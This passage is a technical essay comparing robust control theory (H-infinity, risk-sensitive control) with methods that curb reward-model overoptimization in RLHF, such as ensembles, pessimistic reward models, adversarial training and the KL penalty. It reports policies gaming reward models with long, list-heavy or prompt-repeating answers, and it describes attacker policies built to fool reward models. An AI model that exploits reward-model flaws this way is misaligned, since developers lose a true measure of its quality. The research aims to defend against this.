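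Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss always falls a little further when the winner's score moves away from the loser's, so training keeps stretching the network's internal representations, and new responses can receive extreme scores. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

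λ × (average score in the training batch)²

The penalty was tested with a gold reward model that labeled 51,200 comparisons. The penalized models' rankings agreed best with the gold model's, including on responses from language models not represented in the training data. When a policy was optimized against each reward model, the gold score leveled off in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalized one.

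On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs of graded difficulty, setting λ = 0.01 raised accuracy on hard pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues cite the benchmark creators' finding that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. In a final test with a smaller λ, the policy's responses were 39% shorter than those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate was slightly higher, at 9.0% compared with 8.4%.

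The explanation is less convincing than the results because the penalty does not directly limit how far apart scores can spread. Scores of +10 and −10 average to zero, just as +1 and −1 do.

### Discarding information

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, limit what the reward model can know about a response. An encoder compresses the prompt and response into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and a second network computes the score from that list alone. Training maximizes

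log-likelihood of the preferences − β × KL(compressed representation ‖ standard normal distribution)

The KL term penalizes all the information the encoder retains, so the encoder should keep only what helps predict preferences. This design, called an information bottleneck, only partly addresses the problem of the terse responses, because length does help predict preferences in those data.

In tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the bottleneck usually changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training datasets by less than half a point. On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparisons, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The policies improved more than the reward models did. On prompts asking for help, GPT-4 preferred responses from policies trained with the bottleneck in 41% to 76% of cases, and responses from policies trained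 with an ordinary reward model in 9% to 20%.

On prompts that test harmlessness, quality still declined late in training. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on the policy did about as well on these prompts, and it won more often for two of the four language models. Miao and colleagues stabilized training further with a pessimistic penalty on responses with unusual compressed representations.

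### Searching for the responses that fool the reward model

Fictitious noise works because it enters where the controller acts. In preference learning, the corresponding place is wherever the policy will find undeserved reward, and developers do not know that in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, find it by training a second policy as an attacker. For a target reward model r₁ and another reward model r₂, the attacker maximizes

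r₁ − λr₂

while keeping r₁ above the average score of ordinary responses. The weight λ is greater than 1, so the attacker looks for responses that r₁ likes and r₂ strongly dislikes.

The attacks found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had ranked the two responses wrongly in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked.

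Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an attack as the loser and an ordinary response with an above-average score as the winner. No person has compared these responses. The designer invents the preferences, like the fictitious noise, to make the estimator cautious in a particular direction. They train a new reward model from scratch, attack it again, and repeat. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded.

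Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is a longer safe range of optimization, which is what a margin is supposed to provide. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose a little, from 83.3% to 84.0%, but computing time tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

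Direction mattered here too. A rival method that adds responses taken at random from other prompts also helped, but training remained less stable than with the targeted attacks. Policy quality was highest with around 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell with more, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. By contrast, raising q keeps bringing a minimum-phase loop closer to LQR.

A typical reward model scores a response by multiplying its internal representation of the response by a fixed vector. *HARVE* (2026) compares good responses with ones that exploit known weaknesses, identifies the directions in which their representations differ, and removes those directions from the vector without retraining. This made eight reward models more resistant to such exploits while preserving their general accuracy. However, the test set covers only 13 patterns of reward hacking, and a policy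 under strong optimization may well find others.

### Why there is no recovery theorem

None of these methods has a theorem like the one behind loop transfer recovery. Under that theorem, if the plant is minimum phase, increasing a single parameter q brings the real loop as close to the target LQR loop as the engineer wants. A comparable theorem for learned rewards would have to show that, as some setting increases, policies optimized against the learned reward approach the quality of policies optimized against the true reward.

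Miao and colleagues apply a bound, proved in earlier work, on the difference between a reward model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data of the same kind. But optimized responses are a different kind of data, so the bound does not cover them. Bukharin and colleagues stop their attacks when their own attacker fails, and they acknowledge that it can miss a bad response that all the reward models in use score highly, such as an overlong answer if they all learned from short ones.

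The proof for control also depends on new measurements, which a fixed reward model doesn't get. As q increases, the filter gives less weight to its model and more to the sensor, which keeps measuring the real plant while the controller acts. This lets the filter track a plant whose gain is unknown. Ordinary preference training collects no new human judgments, so if a reward model gives its old data less weight, there is no better data to use instead.

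## Planning for the worst case within a set of errors

Loop transfer recovery repairs an LQG design by distorting its noise model until the design regains its robustness margins. H-infinity control includes robustness in the objective from the start. The engineer specifies how large the errors may be and looks for a controller that works for every error within that limit.

### Average and peak amplification

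Suppose a sine wave of frequency ω disturbs a stable loop. The deviation it causes is a sine wave of the same frequency, |G(jω)| times as large, where G is the transfer function from the disturbance to the deviation. Two norms reduce this curve to a single number:

‖G‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies

The square of the H2 norm is the variance of the deviation when the disturbance is white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. LQG minimizes this kind of average. The H-infinity norm is the peak of the curve. As Doyle notes, it also equals the loop's maximum energy gain, so it limits the amplification of every disturbance, not just sine waves.

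An average can hide a tall, narrow peak. The transfer function √(2a)/(s + a) has an H2 norm of 1 for every positive a, but its peak is √(2/a), which is 1 when a = 2 and 100 when a = 0.0002. With a = 0.0002, the system amplifies strongly only in a narrow band of frequencies, where white noise has very little power but a slow, steady disturbance has all of its power.

The peak also determines how much model error a loop tolerates. Suppose the plant responds 1 + δ times as strongly as its model, where δ is a number or a stable transfer function with its own lag. A signal that passes through δ returns to it through the rest of the loop, whose transfer function is T = L/(1 + L), where L is the loop response from the Nyquist plot. By the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable if the signal shrinks each time around. A design with ‖T‖∞ ≤ γ therefore tolerates every error smaller than 1/γ.

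In Doyle's 1978 example with q = σ = 1, the magnitude of T peaks at 17.9, at zero frequency. The reciprocal of that peak, 5.6%, is exactly the increase in plant gain that makes the loop unstable. The LQG cost does not include the peak of T, so minimizing the cost does nothing to reduce it. Other controllers for the same plant can bring the peak as close to 1 as the engineer likes and so tolerate errors of almost 100%, but they have to react very fast and they let through more sensor noise.

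### A game against the disturbance

To find a controller with a peak below γ, imagine a game. The controller sets u to make the following integral small, and an opponent picks the disturbance w to make it large:

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw) dt

The last term penalizes the opponent for the disturbance's energy. If the system starts at rest and the controller can keep the integral at or below zero for every w, the cost never exceeds γ² times the disturbance energy, so the amplification is at most γ.

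When sensors measure the full state, the solution is again u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. The Riccati equation for P gains one term, in which B₁ is the matrix through which the disturbance enters:

AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ)P = 0

When γ is very large, the new term vanishes and the controller is LQR. As γ falls, the gains increase, until the equation no longer has a usable solution. The engineer can find the lowest achievable γ by trying different values.

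The plant dx/dt = u + w, with Q = R = 1, is simple enough to solve by hand. The feedback gain is K = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²), the peak amplification is √(1 + 1/K²), and the average cost under white noise is (1 + K²)/(2K).

| Design level γ | Gain K | Peak amplification | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (LQR) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 1.15 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1.02 | 5 | 1.02 | 2.60 |

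The first reduction in the peak barely raises the average cost, but the last one more than doubles it. No controller can bring the peak below 1, because holding the state steady against a constant push takes an equal and opposite control input.

When sensors measure only part of the state, the controller needs an estimator. Unlike the LQG filter, the H-infinity estimator depends on the control objective, because it accounts for the worst-case disturbance. The engineer therefore designs it around the most harmful errors.

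Doyle traces the method to a 1981 paper by George Zames, who introduced it to make uncertainty about the plant central to design. A general solution followed in 1984, but it required a series of Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published a derivation that used familiar tools from optimal control, with Riccati equations and an estimator much like those of LQG.

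It is strange to treat wind or sensor hiss as an opponent, because neither is aimed at the frequency where it would do the most harm. Doyle concedes that doing so would seem misguided if it didn't let engineers handle noise and model error with the same mathematics. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," Doyle writes.

Mixed designs try to recover some of that performance by minimizing an average cost while keeping the peak below γ. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) studies learning algorithms that search for such a controller by gradient steps. With plain LQR, the cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so an algorithm that takes small steps and keeps lowering the cost never makes the controller unstable. At the edge of the robustness constraint, however, the cost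 remains finite, so a step that lowers it can still violate the constraint. Two of the paper's three algorithms provably satisfy the constraint throughout the search. A policy trained on a reward model resembles the case without that guarantee, because the proxy reward does not change abruptly when the error exceeds its tolerance.

### A set of plausible reward models

The counterpart in preference learning replaces the single reward model with a set S of plausible ones:

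maximize over π: min over r in S of (E_π[r] − E_π₀[r]) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expression in parentheses is the policy's gain over the reference policy according to reward model r. The subtraction is necessary because only differences between scores are meaningful. Pessimism means optimizing a lower estimate of the reward where the reward model is uncertain.

If the true reward is in S, optimization never leaves the policy worse than the reference policy, however weak the KL penalty. The reference policy has a gain and a KL divergence of zero, so the best policy's smallest gain over the set cannot be negative. The true gain is at least as large as this smallest gain, so it cannot be negative either.

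The benefit of planning for the worst case depends on which rules the set contains. In the example of accuracy x and length y, true quality was x − y²/2 (with c = 1), and optimizing the proxy x + 0.5y made the policy worse than the reference policy once the optimization strength s exceeded 8. Suppose the set contains every rule x + ey with e between 0.3 and 0.7. For a policy that writes longer answers, the worst case is the rule that gives length the least credit, so the best policy is the one for e = 0.3. Its true gain peaks at 5.6 instead of 2 and stays positive until s reaches 22. Beyond that, the policy is again worse than the reference, because every rule in the set still rewards length.

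If the set extends to e = 0 or below, neither lengthening nor shortening the answers increases the worst-case reward. The policy therefore keeps their length unchanged, and its true gain is s at every strength of optimization. This holds even though none of the reward models in the set is the true one. A set can protect a policy as long as it includes a reward model that removes the incentive to exploit the error. But if the set also includes reward models that give no credit for accuracy, the best worst-case policy is the reference policy, which is safe but gains nothing from optimization.

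### Ensembles

The simplest way to build a set is to train the same reward model several times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies on identical data, varying only the random initialization of the last layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r₅)/5

worst case: min(r₁, …, r₅)

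uncertainty-weighted: r̄ − λ × (variance of r₁, …, r₅)

The mean of an ensemble's scores is not pessimistic, because one member's badly inflated score can still raise it. The minimum avoids an overestimate as long as at least one member's score is not too high.

The test followed Gao and colleagues' synthetic design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in the main runs, proxy models of 44 million. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not decline with either pessimistic rule, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average single reward model's by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it.

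In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was substantially worse.

A later analysis connects the three rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the possible rewards of each response and derive a single pessimistic score:

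−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. The first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). Under these assumptions, choosing β also determines λ.

### A confidence region around one model

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to score every response. AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), needs only one reward model. They treat the embedding e, the model's internal representation of a prompt and response, as reliable. They treat the last-layer weights φ, which multiply e to give the score, as uncertain.

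Let M be the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. M measures how well the data cover each direction of the embedding. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data covers well and wide in the others. If 10,000 examples of unit length point in one direction and four point in another, the uncertainty is about b/100 in the first direction and b/2 in the second.

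Now let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Minimizing over the ellipsoid gives an exact formula for the policy's worst-case advantage:

φ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO's penalty applies to the policy's average behavior, whereas ensemble methods usually penalize each response separately. Suppose half the responses differ from the reference in one direction and the other half differ equally in the opposite direction. No single set of weights can overrate both halves, so AdvPO applies no penalty, while a per-response method penalizes all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is the less conservative approach.

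In a synthetic test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell during ordinary training but not with AdvPO. The estimated uncertainty tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward about as well as an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models did. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are about the size of the single proxy, tracked the gap much less well, and on summaries their disagreement was negatively correlated with it.

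GPT-4 and human judges compared policies trained with reward models learned from real human preferences. AdvPO's summaries beat those from ordinary training 75% to 18%, and its dialogue responses won 31% to 20%, with the rest tied. Much of the advantage on summaries came from the reference responses, which an ordinary objective can also use. When ordinary training used the same references, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank to 55% to 39%, while its lead on dialogue hardly changed, at 35.5% to 25%.

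The theorem behind the ellipsoid assumes an infinitely wide network. The reward models in the set also share the same embedding, so if that embedding does not distinguish a good answer from one that exploits the reward model, they will all give the two answers the same score. Miao and colleagues arrive at a similar penalty for their compressed representations, but they measure coverage on the reference policy's responses instead of the preference data.

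### Mixing the nominal and the worst case

A policy that considers only the worst case may turn out mediocre in every case. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, therefore optimize a weighted combination:

w × (objective under the nominal reward) + (1 − w) × (objective under the worst reward in the set)

Their set comes from a Bayesian ensemble, a single network with five output heads. Each head gives a score and a standard deviation that indicates its confidence. The nominal reward for a response is the score from the most confident head, and the worst reward is the lowest score.

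They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters at six values of w and tested it on benchmarks of skills such as arithmetic, common sense and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99 points higher with w = 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 1.40 points higher with w = 0.6. After 800 steps, these advantages had grown to 2.42 and 2.03 points. We would expect this growth if the worst-case term protects against overoptimization. However, the benchmarks measure skills, not whether people prefer the responses, so the evidence is indirect.

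Yan and colleagues argue that underestimating rewards does less harm than overestimating them. Most prompts have many good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, but overrating a bad answer pushes the policy toward it. In their experiments, training on the lowest of the five scores gave better results than training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

### Training the pessimism into the reward model

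Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid an explicit set. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model r to minimize

E_bon(r)[r] − E_π₀[r] + η × (prediction loss of r on the preference data)

Here bon(r) is best-of-64 sampling with r as the reward model. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the reward model currently scores highest, relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses. The loss term counteracts this where the comparisons support a high score, but lowering a score doesn't increase the loss where the comparisons provide no evidence about it.

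Xu and colleagues then trained summarization policies with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones. The KL divergence from the reference policy is in parentheses.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model was a disaster, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table, far from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. (The penalty can itself be read as a kind of worst-case planning, so the two methods overlap.)

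The table supports that conclusion for this task, but it shows little improvement over the usual recipe, which reached 40.2%. The difference was clearer in direct comparisons between the two policies, where the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries 57% of the time. On a second task, writing positive movie reviews, where the true reward was known, the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic reward model led 39.2% to 32.0% with 64 samples but only 36.8% to 34.2% with 128. All the policies and reward models had 1 billion parameters.

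PET also has a theorem: with enough data, its policy does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to an error like the straight-line rule for length. The theorem's bound also contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size.

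### Errors that every member shares

A worst-case guarantee covers only the errors inside the set. If all the reward models in an ensemble score the same response too high, the lowest of their scores is also too high.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often this happens. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. They built one type of ensemble from models with different pretraining. They built the other from models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

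Although the reward models were similarly accurate, two with different pretraining chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the policy's summaries beat the reference policy's 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these summaries. A language model that had not seen those data found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

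Even the most diverse ensembles failed to stop several exploits, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. After training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much text from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained the policy to write factually accurate summaries, it wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors.

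Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of ensembles. Members disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves the policy toward those distant regions, where disagreement is then low even though the error is largest.

Averaging an ensemble can't remove the errors its members share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, with equal variances. Averaging five members removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging infinitely many removes only 50%. Disagreement among members comes only from the individual part, so it can't be used to measure the shared part. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They compare a policy trained on the average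 of n reward models with one trained on the average reward the training procedure would produce. The gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks as 1/√n, but any bias in the second average remains.

In the length example, that average is e = 0.5, which is wrong. More comparisons of the same kind would only narrow the ensemble's spread around that value, so the set would offer less protection.

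*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used ensemble disagreement to decide which comparisons to collect next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model.

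Most developers cannot afford to pretrain several models, so they use cheaper ensembles whose members have even more in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble of separate linear layers on top of a shared network, and it favors taking the minimum of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum generally worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation, although the differences were small. No rule for combining scores can reveal an error that all the members make in the same way.

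### The price of caution

In control, the cost of robustness has a formula, at least in simple cases. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, consider disturbances that are partly random and partly chosen by an opponent. They compare the resulting controller with LQR when the opponent is absent, so that the caution turns out to have been unnecessary. The extra cost lies between two bounds, both proportional to

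1/γ⁴

Halving γ therefore multiplies both bounds by 16. In the one-state plant above, the extra cost is about 1/(8γ⁴) when γ is large, which fits this pattern and explains why the first reduction in the peak raised the cost so little.

The bounds also depend on the plant. The upper bound is inversely proportional to a measure of how easily the control input can move the state in the hardest direction, so robustness sacrifices little performance when the controller can easily move the state in every direction. The lower bound grows with how strongly disturbances can excite the LQR loop. Lee and colleagues prove similar bounds for state estimation, which depend on the quality of the sensors instead of the control input. They do not have such bounds for control and estimation combined, which is the case where LQG loses its margins. In their simulations, though, a plant that was both hard to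 control and hard to observe lost more performance than either weakness alone would suggest.

No comparable formula exists for language models, but the length example shows roughly how much improvement caution can give up. Suppose longer answers were better, with a true reward of x + 0.5y. Optimizing that reward would gain 1.25s, while the cautious policy, which leaves length alone, would gain only s, a fifth less.

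The experiments show signs of the same drawback. A pessimistic reward model and a KL penalty protect against the same error, but in the table from Xu and colleagues, using both did worse than using either alone. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic model reduced the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, below that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

Yan and colleagues show that if a reward model gives every response the same score, reinforcement learning has nothing to optimize, and the policy stays close to where it began. They argue that taking the minimum of several scores narrows the range of scores, which moves training toward this harmless case. To test this, they trained a policy for 200 steps on uninformative scores. Accuracy fell most with a single random score, less with the minimum of several random scores, and least with a constant score. Worst-case training may therefore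 be stable partly because the policy learns less.

However, the mean also narrows the range of scores. For five independent, normally distributed scores, it varies 55% less than a single score, compared with about 33% less for the minimum. If the narrower range were the whole explanation, the mean should be more stable than the minimum. But in longer training runs on real scores, Yan and colleagues found that the mean was less stable, and performance under it eventually declined. Guarding against overestimates therefore seems to help in addition to narrowing the range.

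A more conservative start to training can also amplify reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds this in models that first learn from a fixed dataset, while staying close to the reference policy, and then continue training on new responses. The effect can occur when the hacking comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's data. Developers usually assume that a more conservative first stage makes the second safer.

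### Choosing the size of the set

In an H-infinity design, the engineer also has to choose the set of errors. The engineer typically measures the plant's response at many frequencies, compares it with the model, and picks an error bound that covers the differences. The method then computes the level γ. If the measured errors are smaller than 1/γ, the engineer knows before switching the controller on that the loop will be stable, provided the bound holds for the real plant.

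In preference learning, researchers usually tune the size of the set. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n sampling because it gave the best gold scores, though many other values also worked well. Yan and colleagues tried several values of w and compared the benchmark results. Xu and colleagues derived a value of η that depends on the number of comparisons and the range of possible rewards, but in their experiments they used a preset value from earlier work. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward in best-of-n sampling and leaves the estimate's weight as a free parameter.

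Tuning by results requires a measure of true quality. A developer without a gold model would have to collect human judgments of the optimized policy at each setting, and those judgments would reveal overoptimization directly. Pessimism would still help produce a better policy, but the set of errors would provide no guarantee before the judgments were collected.

A developer can instead define the set by correlation with the proxy, which is easier to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same measure of error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats reward hacking as a game over such a set and derives the worst reward in it in closed form. In several environments, its policies had better worst-case performance than those of ORPO, an earlier method. However, the correlation describes only the behavior on which the developer measured it. Liu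 and colleagues say that one of the field's most important open problems is how to design objectives that stay reliable when the reward model has the wrong form. Until someone solves it, a developer can make the set larger but cannot calculate how large it needs to be.

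## What the KL penalty protects against

The difficult step in worst-case planning is choosing a set of plausible reward models. Developers usually add the KL penalty just to keep the policy close to the reference policy, but the penalty also implicitly defines such a set. The mathematics for deriving the set comes from a branch of control theory that began in the 1970s.

### Penalizing the exponential of cost

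LQG minimizes the average cost, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimized the expected exponential of a quadratic cost instead. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) gives the usual form of this risk-sensitive objective:

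(1/θ) log E[exp(θ × cost)]

A positive θ makes the controller risk-averse and a negative θ makes it risk-seeking. As θ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average.

Suppose one controller always has a cost of 10, while another has a cost of 500 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest. The second has a lower average cost, 5, but with θ = 0.01 its risk-sensitive cost is 91, while the first controller's is still 10.

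Jacobson found that the optimal controller is still linear but that its gains depend on the strength of the noise, so certainty equivalence no longer holds. The one-state plant dx/dt = u + w, with Q = R = 1, shows how. If w is white noise of intensity W, the risk-sensitive gain is

K = 1/√(1 − 2θW)

whereas the LQR gain is 1 for any W. This is also the H-infinity gain for the same plant with γ = 1/√(2θW). With W = 1, for example, θ = 0.375 gives K = 2, the gain of the H-infinity design for γ = 1.15. As θ approaches 0.5 the gain grows without limit, and beyond that point the equation has no solution.

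Jacobson had already shown that risk-sensitive controllers also solve certain games. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, generalized the link to H-infinity control. They showed that the optimal risk-sensitive controller in the steady state is the one that maximizes a particular entropy integral among all controllers that keep the peak amplification below a given γ.

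### Exponentials and KL divergence

The link works because of the inequality that also limits how much improvement a given KL divergence can bring. If P is the engineer's model of what may happen and Q is any other distribution, then

E_Q[cost] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θ × cost)]

The two sides are equal when Q is P with each probability multiplied by exp(θ × cost) and then rescaled to sum to 1. The risk-sensitive cost is therefore the largest value of average cost minus KL/θ that an opponent can reach by changing the probabilities. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) calls this the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula. In the example with two controllers, the opponent does best by raising the chance of disaster from 1% to 60%. The average cost is then 300, and subtracting KL/θ, which is 209, leaves 91.

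The inequality also gives a guarantee when the engineer's model P is wrong. If the real system follows Q, its average cost is at most the risk-sensitive cost under P plus KL(Q ‖ P)/θ. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* derives such a bound for quantum systems and compares 1/θ with γ² in H-infinity control. LQG has no comparable guarantee.

### The penalty as an opponent

In preference learning, the KL term constrains the policy, not an opponent. The maximum of the penalized objective is β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)], where r is the proxy reward. This is the risk-seeking version of the formula, so the objective seems optimistic.

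The opponent appears when we apply the inequality to the penalty itself. Let D(y) be an amount to subtract from the proxy reward of each response y. The inequality becomes

E_π[D] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β log E_π₀[exp(D/β)]

Now allow only reductions that satisfy

E_π₀[exp(D/β)] ≤ 1

The last term is then zero or negative, so no allowed reduction can lower the policy's average reward by more than β KL(π ‖ π₀). One reduction lowers it by exactly that much, namely D = β log(π/π₀). It is allowed because the average of π/π₀ under the reference policy is 1. Therefore

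E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = min over allowed D of E_π[r − D]

A policy's penalized score is thus its average reward in the worst allowed case. If the true reward is r − D for some allowed D, the policy's average true reward is at least its penalized score.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for multi-step reinforcement learning, showing that a policy trained with a convex penalty is also optimal for a particular worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the allowed reductions in reward for the KL penalty and several related penalties.

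### Three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the policy with the highest penalized score gives them with probabilities 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. In the worst allowed case, the opponent raises A's reward by 0.84 and lowers B's by 0.16 and C's by 1.16. All three rewards are then 0.84, which is also the policy's penalized score. Because the rewards are equal, no change to the policy would help against this worst case. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition.

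The constraint limits how far the opponent can lower the reward of any single response. Every term in the average is positive, so π₀(y) exp(D(y)/β) cannot exceed 1, and therefore

D(y) ≤ β log(1/π₀(y))

For C, the limit is 2.3 with β = 1 and 0.46 with β = 0.2. The constraint depends only on D/β, so halving β halves every allowed reduction. Optimizing harder therefore reduces robustness in the sense that a weaker penalty gives a higher penalized score but guarantees it against a proportionally smaller set of errors.

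The limit also applies to groups of similar responses. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time and the reward model overrates all of them equally, the penalty can offset an overestimate of at most 2.5β, or 0.25 points when β = 0.1. A single long response may be so improbable that its own limit is very large, but that helps little if the reward model overrates a whole style.

### Errors outside the set

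Even these limits overstate the protection. By Jensen's inequality, an allowed reduction cannot be positive on average under the reference policy, so the reward model may overrate C only if it underrates something else. The set therefore excludes a reward model that overrates C and scores A and B correctly.

A short calculation extends the guarantee to such errors. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing that matters, so we can subtract c = β log E_π₀[exp(D/β)] from the error D to bring it into the set, and then subtract c from the guaranteed reward. For the best penalized policy, this gives

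true reward ≥ β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)] − β log E_π₀[exp(D/β)]

Suppose C's true reward is 0, so the reward model overrates it by 2 points. The reference policy then has an average true reward of 0.40.

| β | Probability of C | Limit on C's reduction | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 9.2 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 32% | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
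| 0.2 | 97% | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With β = 4, the guarantee shows that optimization improved the policy. Lowering β to 1 improves the policy further, but the guarantee is then too weak to show that it improved at all. With β = 0.5, the policy is worse than the reference policy.

Which errors are tolerable depends on the penalty strength β. When β is large, improvement is guaranteed if, on the reference policy's responses, the variance of the reward model's error is smaller than the variance of its scores. When β is close to zero, one badly overrated response can void the guarantee, because the largest overestimate, measured from the average error, must be smaller than the best response's lead over the average score.

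The guarantee can also be very conservative. In the example of accuracy and length (with c = 1 and e = 0.5), the policy stays better than the reference policy until the optimization strength s = 1/β reaches 8, but the formula guarantees an improvement only up to about s = 0.5. From s = 1 onward it guarantees nothing, because the reward model overrates extreme lengths so much that E_π₀[exp(D/β)] is infinite.

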